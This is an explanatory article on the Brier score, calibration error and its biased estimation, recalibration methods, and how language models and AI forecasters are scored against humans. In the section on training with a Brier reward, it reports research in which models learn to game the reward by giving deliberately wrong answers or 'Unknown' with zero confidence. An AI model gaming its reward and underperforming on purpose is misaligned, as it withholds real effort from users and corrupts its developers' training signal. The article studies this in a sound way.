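The slightly overconfident forecaster has an expected score of 0.355, which is 0.015 worse than the other forecaster's. That gap is smaller than the standard error of either score. But if both people forecast the same 1,000 days, a researcher can compare their scores day by day. The overconfident forecaster does better by 0.045 on 80% of days and worse by 0.255 on the rest. These differences vary much less than the scores themselves, and their average has a standard error of 0.004. The gap of 0.015 is about four standard errors, so 1,000 days are enough to detect it.

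### Most forecasts occur only once

The calibration term compares each forecast with how often each class occurred when that forecast was made. Murphy's formula assumes that the forecaster uses a limited set of values, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. A neural network might output 0.70312 for one image and 0.70318 for the next, and it almost never repeats a whole probability vector.

If no two cases have the same forecast, grouping cases by forecast puts each one in its own group. The class frequencies in each group are then the case's one-hot label, so the calibration term is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, averaged over cases, which is the whole Brier score. The formula therefore attributes the entire score to miscalibration, even if the forecasts are the true probabilities.

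*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure with the continuous ranked probability score. Their rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport scored 0.75. No two forecasts were identical, so grouping identical forecasts gave a calibration term equal to the whole score, 0.75. Three other ways of splitting the score gave calibration terms between 0.08 and 0.18.

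### How binning makes calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated

The usual solution is to put similar forecasts in the same bin, as ECE does. But the accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of cases, so it will rarely equal the true rate.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence very close to 70%. Each has about a 70% chance of being right, and the true calibration error is zero. If a bin holds ten of these predictions, the chance that exactly seven are right is only 27%. Otherwise the bin's accuracy differs from its average confidence, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. The table gives the average estimated ECE for different numbers of equally full bins.

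| Bins | Predictions per bin | Average ECE | Average calibration term (one-column scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.112 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Every row uses the same classifier, which has a one-column Brier score of 0.21. With one prediction per bin, the calibration term equals the entire score.

Real calibration errors are often no larger than these effects of chance. *V-ECE* studies 176 binary classifiers in a benchmark where the true average gap is known, and the median gap is 0.012. Most of the estimators that use the same cases to compute the frequencies and measure the gaps overestimated the true gap between 69% and 98% of the time.

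Chance also inflates the ECE by different amounts for different models. In the ten-bin row, a calibrated classifier with a confidence of 95% would have an average ECE of about 0.017 instead of 0.037, because the outcomes of near-certain predictions vary less. Someone comparing the two classifiers would probably conclude that the more accurate one was better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated.

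Using fewer bins reduces this effect but creates the opposite problem, because errors inside a wide bin can cancel. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas examined a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10. For predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy almost agreed, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% of the time when it predicted class 8. They recommend grouping predictions by predicted class as well as by confidence, and call calibration within these groups top-label calibration.

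The position of the bins matters too. With ten bins of equal width, about 92% of that network's predictions fell into the top bin, leaving few for the other nine. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, but they may be very wide where forecasts are rare. Gupta and Ramdas plotted their comparisons of calibration error for every number of bins from 5 to 25 so that readers could see whether the choice mattered. Chatterjee and Barber note that methods that choose the bins from the data are sensitive to their tuning settings and can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

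### What happens inside the bins

Binning also makes the three-term formula inexact. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive the missing terms in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. For yes-or-no events, the average squared error in a bin is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance is the variance of the outcomes, plus the variance of the forecasts, minus twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes. The three-term formula leaves out the forecast variance and the covariance term, which are both zero when all the forecasts in a bin are the same.

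In the earlier example of a bin with forecasts of 60% and 80%, the formula gave 0.58 instead of 0.40. On Brier's scale, the variance of the two forecasts adds 0.02 and the covariance term subtracts 0.20, which brings the total to 0.40.

Stephenson and his co-authors illustrate this with 4,928 forecasts, from seven climate models, of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts' one-column Brier score was 0.19. With a single bin, the calibration term and the resolution were both zero, so the three terms added up to the uncertainty, 0.25, and did not reflect the forecasts' skill.

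Stephenson and colleagues add the two missing terms to the resolution because a one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. The resolution then depends much less on the number of bins, and the terms sum to the score again. This does not correct for chance variation in the test data, and the calibration term in their example still grew as they used more bins.

### Subtracting the effect of chance

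The amount that chance adds is predictable, so a researcher can subtract it. Suppose n_k cases received the same forecast, and the true class frequencies among such cases are c. The observed frequencies ĉ miss c by a squared distance of (1 − |c|²)/n_k on average. Nobody knows c, but (1 − |ĉ|²)/(n_k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this amount. The corrected calibration term is therefore the average over cases of

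$$|p - \hat{c}|^2 - \frac{1 - |\hat{c}|^2}{n_k - 1}$$

Ferro and Fricker (2012) correct the decomposition of the Brier score by subtracting an estimate of the bias from the calibration error. They subtract the same amount from the resolution, because chance also makes the groups look more different from each other than they are. The two corrections cancel, so the total is still the Brier score. A smaller adjustment allows for the base rates, which are also estimated from the data.

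The corrected term is right on average but can be negative. If ten predictions have a confidence of 70% and seven are right, the one-column estimate is 0 − 0.21/9 = −0.023. If all ten are right, it is 0.09. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the upward bias. The correction needs at least two cases per bin, and it cannot detect miscalibration that cancels out within a bin.

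Subtraction works because the calibration term uses squared distances. For errors that use unsquared distances, as ECE does, *V-ECE* proves that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting. For yes-or-no events, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true frequency, and a polynomial can't equal an absolute value because an absolute value has a sharp corner.

Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) describes a consequence of the same bias for forecasters: the usual split overstates how much they could improve their score by recalibrating. With 100 bins of ten predictions, replacing each forecast with the accuracy in its bin appears to improve the calibrated classifier's one-column score from 0.21 to 0.189. But those accuracies mostly reflect luck, and using them for new cases would worsen the expected score from 0.21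 to 0.231.

### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a way to avoid choosing bins in 2021. They assume that an event should not happen less often when its forecast probability is higher. Isotonic regression finds the recalibrated probabilities that fit the outcomes best under this assumption. It sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbours whenever the observed frequency would otherwise fall. For example:

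| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The event happened after the 0.3 forecast but not after 0.4 or 0.6, so the method merges the three cases and gives each the event's frequency among them, 1/3. The one-column score is 0.187 for the original forecasts, 0.111 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the base rate. Siegert's subtraction gives a calibration term of 0.076, a resolution of 0.139 and an uncertainty of 0.25.

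The terms add up exactly and are never negative, and two researchers with the same data will get the same answer. Arnold and colleagues report that Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption as natural, since practitioners routinely dismiss decreasing frequencies as artifacts. But the method fits and scores the recalibrated forecasts on the same cases, so chance can still inflate the calibration term, and the 0.076 above means very little because it comes from only six cases.

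### Why many classes make full calibration so hard to estimate

Isotonic regression relies on sorting, and probability vectors have no natural order. They can be binned in principle, but the number of bins grows quickly with the number of classes. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes, 1,001 for five and 3,003 for six.

Each occupied group adds chance error to the estimated calibration term. The total is roughly the number of occupied groups divided by the number of cases, multiplied by the average of 1 − |c|². Suppose that average is 0.34, as for the truthful weather forecaster, and a test set has 10,000 cases that cover every possible vector. A perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to have a calibration term of 0.002 with three classes, 0.034 with five and 0.10 with six. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible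 to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, estimate the class frequencies for each forecast without bins. They average the labels of the other cases, giving more weight to cases with similar probability vectors. They then plug these frequencies into the formula for refinement and subtract the result from the average score, which can be computed without them, to estimate the calibration error. The method works for the Brier score, log loss and other differentiable proper scores.

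Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n cases, and the random error in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible in a large enough test set. They leave a general bias correction as an open problem. But the researcher has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the method compares every case with every other, which takes about 100 million comparisons for 10,000 images. In *V-ECE*'s tests on classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, an estimator of this kind overestimated the calibration error 99% of the time.

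Even with a good estimator, the best recalibration method depends on which proper score defines the calibration error. For the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, Popordanoska and her co-authors found that isotonic regression reduced the class-wise calibration error derived from the Brier score by 42%, compared with 20% for temperature scaling. Both methods reduced the log loss version of the error by 52%. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression increased the log loss version for five of six networks.

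### Testing a recalibration on new cases

An estimator of the calibration term can avoid overestimating it on average by never scoring a recalibration function on the cases used to fit it. *V-ECE* divides the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function to four of them, and measures how much the function lowers the score on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. No function of the forecasts can lower the expected score by more than the calibration term, so the estimate can exceed the true value only through random error. A poor recalibration function makes the estimate too low on average.

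For the calibrated classifier, the ordinary calibration term averages 0.021 when the frequencies come from ten predictions per bin. But using the same frequencies as predictions on new cases makes the score worse by 0.021, which correctly suggests that recalibration would not help.

But the method misses much of the calibration error. Its typical estimate of the squared calibration error, the kind that is part of the Brier score, was 30% of the true value with many classes and 37% with two. The paper's version for unsquared distances recovered much more, 84% with two classes, because it only has to determine whether each forecast is too high or too low. These figures come from real classifiers' predictions with artificial labels, and miscalibration in other kinds of model may be easier or harder to detect.

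### Histogram binning on CIFAR-100

An unreliable measure of calibration can also lead researchers to choose a worse model, as in Resin's case study of histogram binning. Researchers normally rescale the class probabilities after binning so that they add up to 1, but Gupta and Ramdas recommended skipping this step.

They had good reasons not to rescale. Without rescaling, histogram binning had the lowest class-wise ECE, or tied for the lowest, for all four networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the error from 0.0022 to 0.0016, while the rescaled version raised it to 0.0023. They also proved that with at least k calibration cases in every bin, the expected class-wise ECE is at most √(1/(2k)) for any data distribution. Rescaling invalidates that guarantee. Their claim was only about class-wise ECE, and they warned that a well-calibrated classifier is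 not necessarily accurate, but they did not report accuracy or a proper score for the recalibrated classifiers.

Resin used the predictions that Gupta and Ramdas had released for seven image classifiers. Three networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and a wide ResNet, were each trained twice, once on the Brier score and once on focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The seventh classifier was a DenseNet-121 trained on focal loss. He compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and a smoothed isotonic regression, each with and without rescaling. He estimated the calibration terms by isotonic regression on each class.

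The table gives averages over the seven classifiers, converted to Brier's scale. Resin's CIFAR-10 figures are ten times larger than those in the table, and the CIFAR-100 figures are the same.

| Recalibration | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-100 score | CIFAR-100 calibration term | CIFAR-100 resolution | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.183 | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
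| Histogram binning, rescaled | 0.124 | 0.532 | 0.036 | 0.494 | 48.3% |
| Isotonic | 0.078 | 0.333 | 0.021 | 0.677 | 77.0% |
| Isotonic, rescaled | 0.077 | 0.324 | 0.034 | 0.699 | 77.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.077 | 0.323 | 0.035 | 0.702 | 77.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.076 | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning without rescaling has by far the lowest calibration term in the table, so Gupta and Ramdas were right about what they measured. But it also has by far the lowest resolution and the worst Brier score on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%.

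The number of bins explains much of the damage. Gupta and Ramdas used 5,000 images to fit 15 bins with equal numbers of cases, or about 333 images per bin. Only about 50 of those images belong to each CIFAR-100 class, so even if all 50 landed in the top bin, the class would make up only 15% of it. A predicted probability of 99% would therefore be cut to 15% or less. An average image also falls into the top bin for six or seven classes, and the class with the highest frequency in its top bin becomes the prediction, even if the network gave another class a higher probability. The damage is smaller on CIFAR-10, which has about 500 images per class, enough to fill a whole bin.

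Resin's other estimates target full calibration. With them, the calibration term for histogram binning without rescaling on CIFAR-100 is 0.331 instead of 0.003, although the predictions and their Brier score are the same.

Plain isotonic regression without rescaling has the same tradeoff to a lesser degree. It almost halved the calibration term but lost slightly more in resolution than it gained in calibration, because it gives many different probabilities the same value. The smoothed version draws straight lines between the middles of the steps, which keeps different probabilities distinct. With rescaling, it had the best score on both datasets and kept all the resolution. The improvement over the original networks is small, from 0.327 to 0.320 on CIFAR-100, but the only loss was 0.2 points of accuracy.

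### Judging recalibration methods by the change in score

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, recommend comparing recalibration methods mainly by the change in the Brier score, which they call post-hoc improvement. Recalibration can't reduce the refinement term, so a lower expected score means a smaller calibration term. The score also gets worse if a method discards information, as histogram binning did on CIFAR-100. This comparison doesn't require estimating either term.

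Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Binning methods looked good on a 15-bin ECE but often made the Brier score worse, and smooth functions generally did better. They still report the ECE as a diagnostic but don't rank methods by it.

The benefit of recalibration depends on the model. On image tasks with several classes, the best method, structured matrix scaling, outperformed about 95% of the other methods, while leaving the forecasts unchanged outperformed fewer than 20%. Structured matrix scaling extends temperature scaling from one adjustable number to K(K + 1), with penalties to limit overfitting. On yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, with older kinds of model, no method outperformed more than about 60% of the others, and leaving the forecasts unchanged outperformed about half. The benchmark does not include language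 models, and it ran every method with fixed settings.

A small improvement in score after recalibration doesn't show that a model was already well calibrated, because the recalibration method may be too weak to fix the problem. It therefore makes sense to report the original score, its standard error, and the improvement from a recalibration function fitted on separate cases. An ECE is easier to interpret alongside the number and type of bins and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance with the same forecasts. A researcher can estimate that baseline by drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities, as Kull and his co-authors did for CIFAR-10.

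### Calibration and refinement during training

The same idea affects when to stop training a classifier. Researchers usually check a network after each pass through the training data (an epoch) and keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that calibration and refinement often reach their best values at different epochs, so the version with the lowest total loss may have neither the best calibration nor the best refinement.

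In one experiment, a ResNet-18 network was trained on CIFAR-10 and its validation log loss was split into the two terms. Once a network separates the training images well, it often becomes more and more confident, because this lowers its training loss. It then becomes overconfident on new images, while its ability to tell the classes apart may still be improving.

For example, suppose the calibration term is 0.01 and the refinement term 0.10 after epoch 50, and 0.04 and 0.08 after epoch 80. The total rises from 0.11 to 0.12, so ordinary early stopping keeps the network from epoch 50. But if recalibration then removes the whole calibration term, the network from epoch 80 is better, with a score of 0.08 against 0.10.

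Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version of the model with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. This loss estimates refinement without bins. Its accuracy depends on how well temperature scaling removes the miscalibration, but because the method fits only one number, it is unlikely to fit noise in the validation set.

They tested the method with two networks on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. The method gave a lower test log loss than choosing the epoch by the ordinary validation loss, even when both were temperature-scaled at the end. It also helped on most of the 65 larger datasets in a collection of 196 tabular datasets, though the results were noisier on small or easy ones. To avoid fitting a temperature after every epoch, they suggest choosing the epoch by the validation Brier score instead of the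 log loss, because sudden changes in calibration during training affect the Brier score less.

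## Brier scores of language models and AI forecasters

Researchers can apply the Brier score directly to an image classifier because it outputs a probability for every class, but a language model writes text, so they first have to ask it for probabilities. How they ask determines which version of the score they can use.

### A probability for every option, or a single confidence

A researcher can ask a model for a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question and compute the full Brier score. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares this scheme with ordinary testing, where the model names one answer, on ARC, a set of school science questions. The agreement between the two schemes was 0.86. The ordinary test agreed more closely, at 0.93 to 0.98, with versions of itself that had reworded instructions, shuffled options or numbers instead of letters. Asking for a full distribution therefore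 changed the results more than these small prompt changes did.

A free-form question such as "Who designed this bridge?" has no fixed list of answers to spread probability over, so the model usually gives one answer and a probability that it is right. Researchers then treat the answer's correctness as a yes-or-no event and use the one-column Brier score. The scores below use that scale, from 0 to 1, unless noted otherwise.

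Some benchmarks, such as *ConfidenceBench* and the event-forecasting test *WorldReasoner* (2026), collect a single confidence even when the options are known. *WorldReasoner* calls its method a "reduced multiclass scoring rule". Unlike the full Brier score, the reduced score does not depend on how the model would divide the remaining probability among the other options.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead adapts the multiclass formula to free-form forecasts by assuming that the model gives zero probability to every answer it did not name. If the model states confidence q, it scores (1 − q)² for a right answer and 1 + q² for a wrong one, where the 1 comes from giving the true answer zero probability. A wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore scores 1, whereas the one-column rule would give it a perfect 0.

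### A less calibrated model with a better score

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states a confidence of 75% has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.75² = 0.1125. The table compares this model with two perfectly calibrated models.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | One-column Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |

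The 90% model scores better than the 50% model because it answers more questions correctly. Miscalibration adds 0.0225 to its score, and the remaining 0.09 comes from its 10% error rate. It would still score better at any stated confidence above 50%.

The 10% model has the best score of the three, although it is nearly always wrong. The uncertainty term is the same for two people who forecast the same weather. But each language model forecasts its own correctness, so the outcomes differ between models even when the questions are identical. A model with accuracy a has an uncertainty of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 10% or 90% of the time.

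Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, faced this problem when they trained programs to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. They call the Brier score inconvenient for comparisons across models and also use a version rescaled by each model's average success, which works much like a skill score. They also point out that ranking models only by the quality of these predictions would put a model that always fails at the top, because its failures are perfectly predictable.

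*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that was accurate but underconfident. It was about 94% accurate at spotting immature white blood cells, a possible sign of cancer, but it had learned from human probability judgments and was about as cautious as people are. Its calibration term was therefore 0.036, equivalent to a typical gap of 19 percentage points between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The paper reports calibration, resolution and accuracy separately. Novices who practised with the cautious classifier became better calibrated, while those who saw a recalibrated version did not.

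### Evaluations that report both measures

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, requires models to give a confidence with each answer. It reports accuracy and a calibration error, but not a Brier score. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins.

*ConfidenceBench* reports a Brier score and an ECE for 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The last column of the table adds a skill score, computed from the published averages. It measures roughly how much better each did than it would have by always stating its own average accuracy.

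| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
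| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

The volunteer had the lowest ECE but only the third-best Brier score. Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE, and both gaps are larger than the variation between runs. *ConfidenceBench* names Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model based on its Brier score. GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE, though the difference is within the noise.

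The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have nearly the same Brier score. Gemini was wrong on 17% of the questions and the volunteer on about 30%, but the volunteer was much better at telling which answers were wrong.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from a random guesser who states 25% confidence. One was Claude Opus 4.1, which was right 67% of the time. The guesser scores better only because its failures are easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 scored better than it would have by always stating 67%, so its confidence carried information about whether its answers were correct.

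In another recent evaluation, miscalibration did account for most of a bad Brier score. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They dropped eight that had already been solved and five that were badly posed. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, against a success rate of 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time, and its ECE was 0.513.

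Khaitan and colleagues also give the success rate in each of five probability ranges, so the score can be split approximately. The calibration term is 0.267, the resolution 0.010 and the uncertainty 0.093, so about three quarters of the score is miscalibration. The probabilities still helped to rank the conjectures: the model settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. If it had stated 10.3% for every conjecture, it would have scored 0.093, better than any model on *ConfidenceBench*.

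The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated as promising, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated. It might be less overconfident on problems that someone else chose.

### Training a model with a Brier reward

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models. The model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence honestly, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a right answer the model was certain of.

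In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the one-column Brier score from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model that states confidence q receives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This reward equals 1 minus the free-form score in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*.

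Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

$$p - (q - p)^2 - p(1 - p) = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is the usual penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. A model that reports q = p therefore has an expected score of p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability of being right.

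A proper scoring rule does not by itself make a model give its best answer, because it only rewards honest confidence in whichever answer the model chooses. When the negative Brier score is the whole reward, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). If its best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, that is −0.21. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward.

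Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on questions about a set of supporting texts, some of which they had removed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
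| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier score counts double in the reward, an honest answer has a negative expected reward if its chance of being right is below one half, so a model gets more reward by giving up on hard questions. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another.

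Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on similar questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several texts. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
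| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the ECE and the Brier score both equalled the error rate, 0.37, as they do for any model that always states 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The Brier score fell to 0.21. Most of this improvement came from better calibration, since a model that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.235. The rest came from giving right answers higher confidence, on average, than wrong ones. Calibration was considerably worse on the other datasets, though still better than after ordinary training.

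Part of the gain came from the prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that reasoning, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09. Adding the same reasoning to the ordinarily trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

Later experiments found larger losses of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared RLCR with correctness-only training on mathematics problems. RLCR lowered accuracy by 2.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 with Qwen3-8B and 7.4 with a model from the Llama family. Under the theorem, the best possible model loses no accuracy, but real training stops well short of that model.

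Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls by the square of this second number if the answer is wrong, and by the squared difference between the two confidences if it is right. Their version lost less accuracy than RLCR on all three models, between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and had a lower ECE. But the extra terms make the reward improper. If both terms have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would maximise its expected reward by stating 40%. This may help against overconfidence, but a model that fully optimised the reward would be underconfident.

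In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) also ask the model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. They train the first number to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and the second to match whether the particular answer was right. On mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method had an ECE of 0.028 and a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.092 and 0.142 for RLCR.

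Their results with a 30-billion-parameter model show the two measures disagreeing:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite (confidence stated only before reasoning) | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |

CoCA-lite has a lower ECE than RLCR, but its Brier score is almost exactly what it would get by stating 83% for every answer. Its AUROC is close to chance, so its confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. RLCR would be much better for deciding which answers to check by hand.

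None of these methods makes a model reliable on unfamiliar material. SimpleQA is a set of obscure factual questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model got about 5% of them right. After RLCR training on mathematics, the model had a Brier score of 0.399 on SimpleQA, whereas stating 5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.048.

### How ForecastBench and Metaculus score forecasts

Forecasting benchmarks use questions about future events, so nobody can look up the answers. ForecastBench has yes-or-no questions and scores forecasts with the one-column Brier score. Some of its questions come from datasets such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

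Dataset questions and market questions produce very different scores. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.091 on dataset questions and 0.062 on market questions, while GPT-4o scored 0.175 and 0.085. GPT-4o scored better on market questions than the superforecasters did on dataset questions, although the superforecasters did better on each kind. Leaving out a category of questions also changes the score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI forecasting system, uses several question sets and excludes markets on sports and the weather from one of them, so a raw score on that set can't be compared with one from the full benchmark.

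To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula. The adjusted score for question i is

$$\mathrm{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar{\gamma}$$

where γ_i is an estimate of the question's difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty. Suppose the average is 0.12. A forecaster who scores 0.05 on easy questions with a difficulty of 0.04 has an adjusted score of 0.13. Another who scores 0.18 on hard questions with a difficulty of 0.20 has an adjusted score of 0.10, which is better. The adjustment is only as good as the difficulty estimates, and it doesn't separate calibration from resolution.

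In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced this score on its leaderboard with an index, 100 × (1 − √S), where S is the average adjusted score. Higher is better, and a score of 0.25 becomes 50. The square root makes the numbers easier to read, but it weakens the incentive to forecast honestly when there are few questions. On a single question without adjustment, √S is the absolute error, which is not a proper score. With hundreds of questions, the average hardly varies with any one outcome, so the problem nearly disappears.

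Metaculus, a forecasting platform, scores forecasts with logarithms instead of squared errors. Its head-to-head score for two forecasters on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. If a bot gives 60% to an event that happens and a human gives 70%, the bot scores −15.4. Both answered the same question, so its difficulty largely cancels out and nobody has to estimate it. But the score depends on the opponent, so a bot can score higher against weaker humans.

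### Parity between AI and human forecasters

On Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots has almost caught up with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bot team's average head-to-head score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The bots would average −20.03 if they gave 49% to the outcome that occurred whenever the professionals gave it 60%. At −0.26, they would give it 59.8%. The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

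The gap is small, but either team could still be modestly better. For the spring tournament, Metaculus put the 95% confidence interval at −4.87 to 2.37.

Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the gap between AI models and elite human forecasters was closing (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, as de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but probably still trailed the best of them on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

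Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes how much the ForecastBench result means. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that many "market questions" can be answered from sports databases or climate records and do not resemble the problems that decision-makers bring to forecasters. It also points to evidence that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. A system that copies prices gets the market's Brier score and calibration without showing any forecasting ability of its own.

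AI systems and humans can have equal Brier scores without being equally well calibrated, because better resolution can make up for worse calibration. Comparing their calibration would require checking each group's stated probabilities against outcomes on the same questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still finds that the systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

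Good average calibration could also hide large errors on a particular subject. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year, and it solved one. A 5% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.9025, almost the worst possible, but in a round of 500 questions it raises the average Brier score by less than 0.002.
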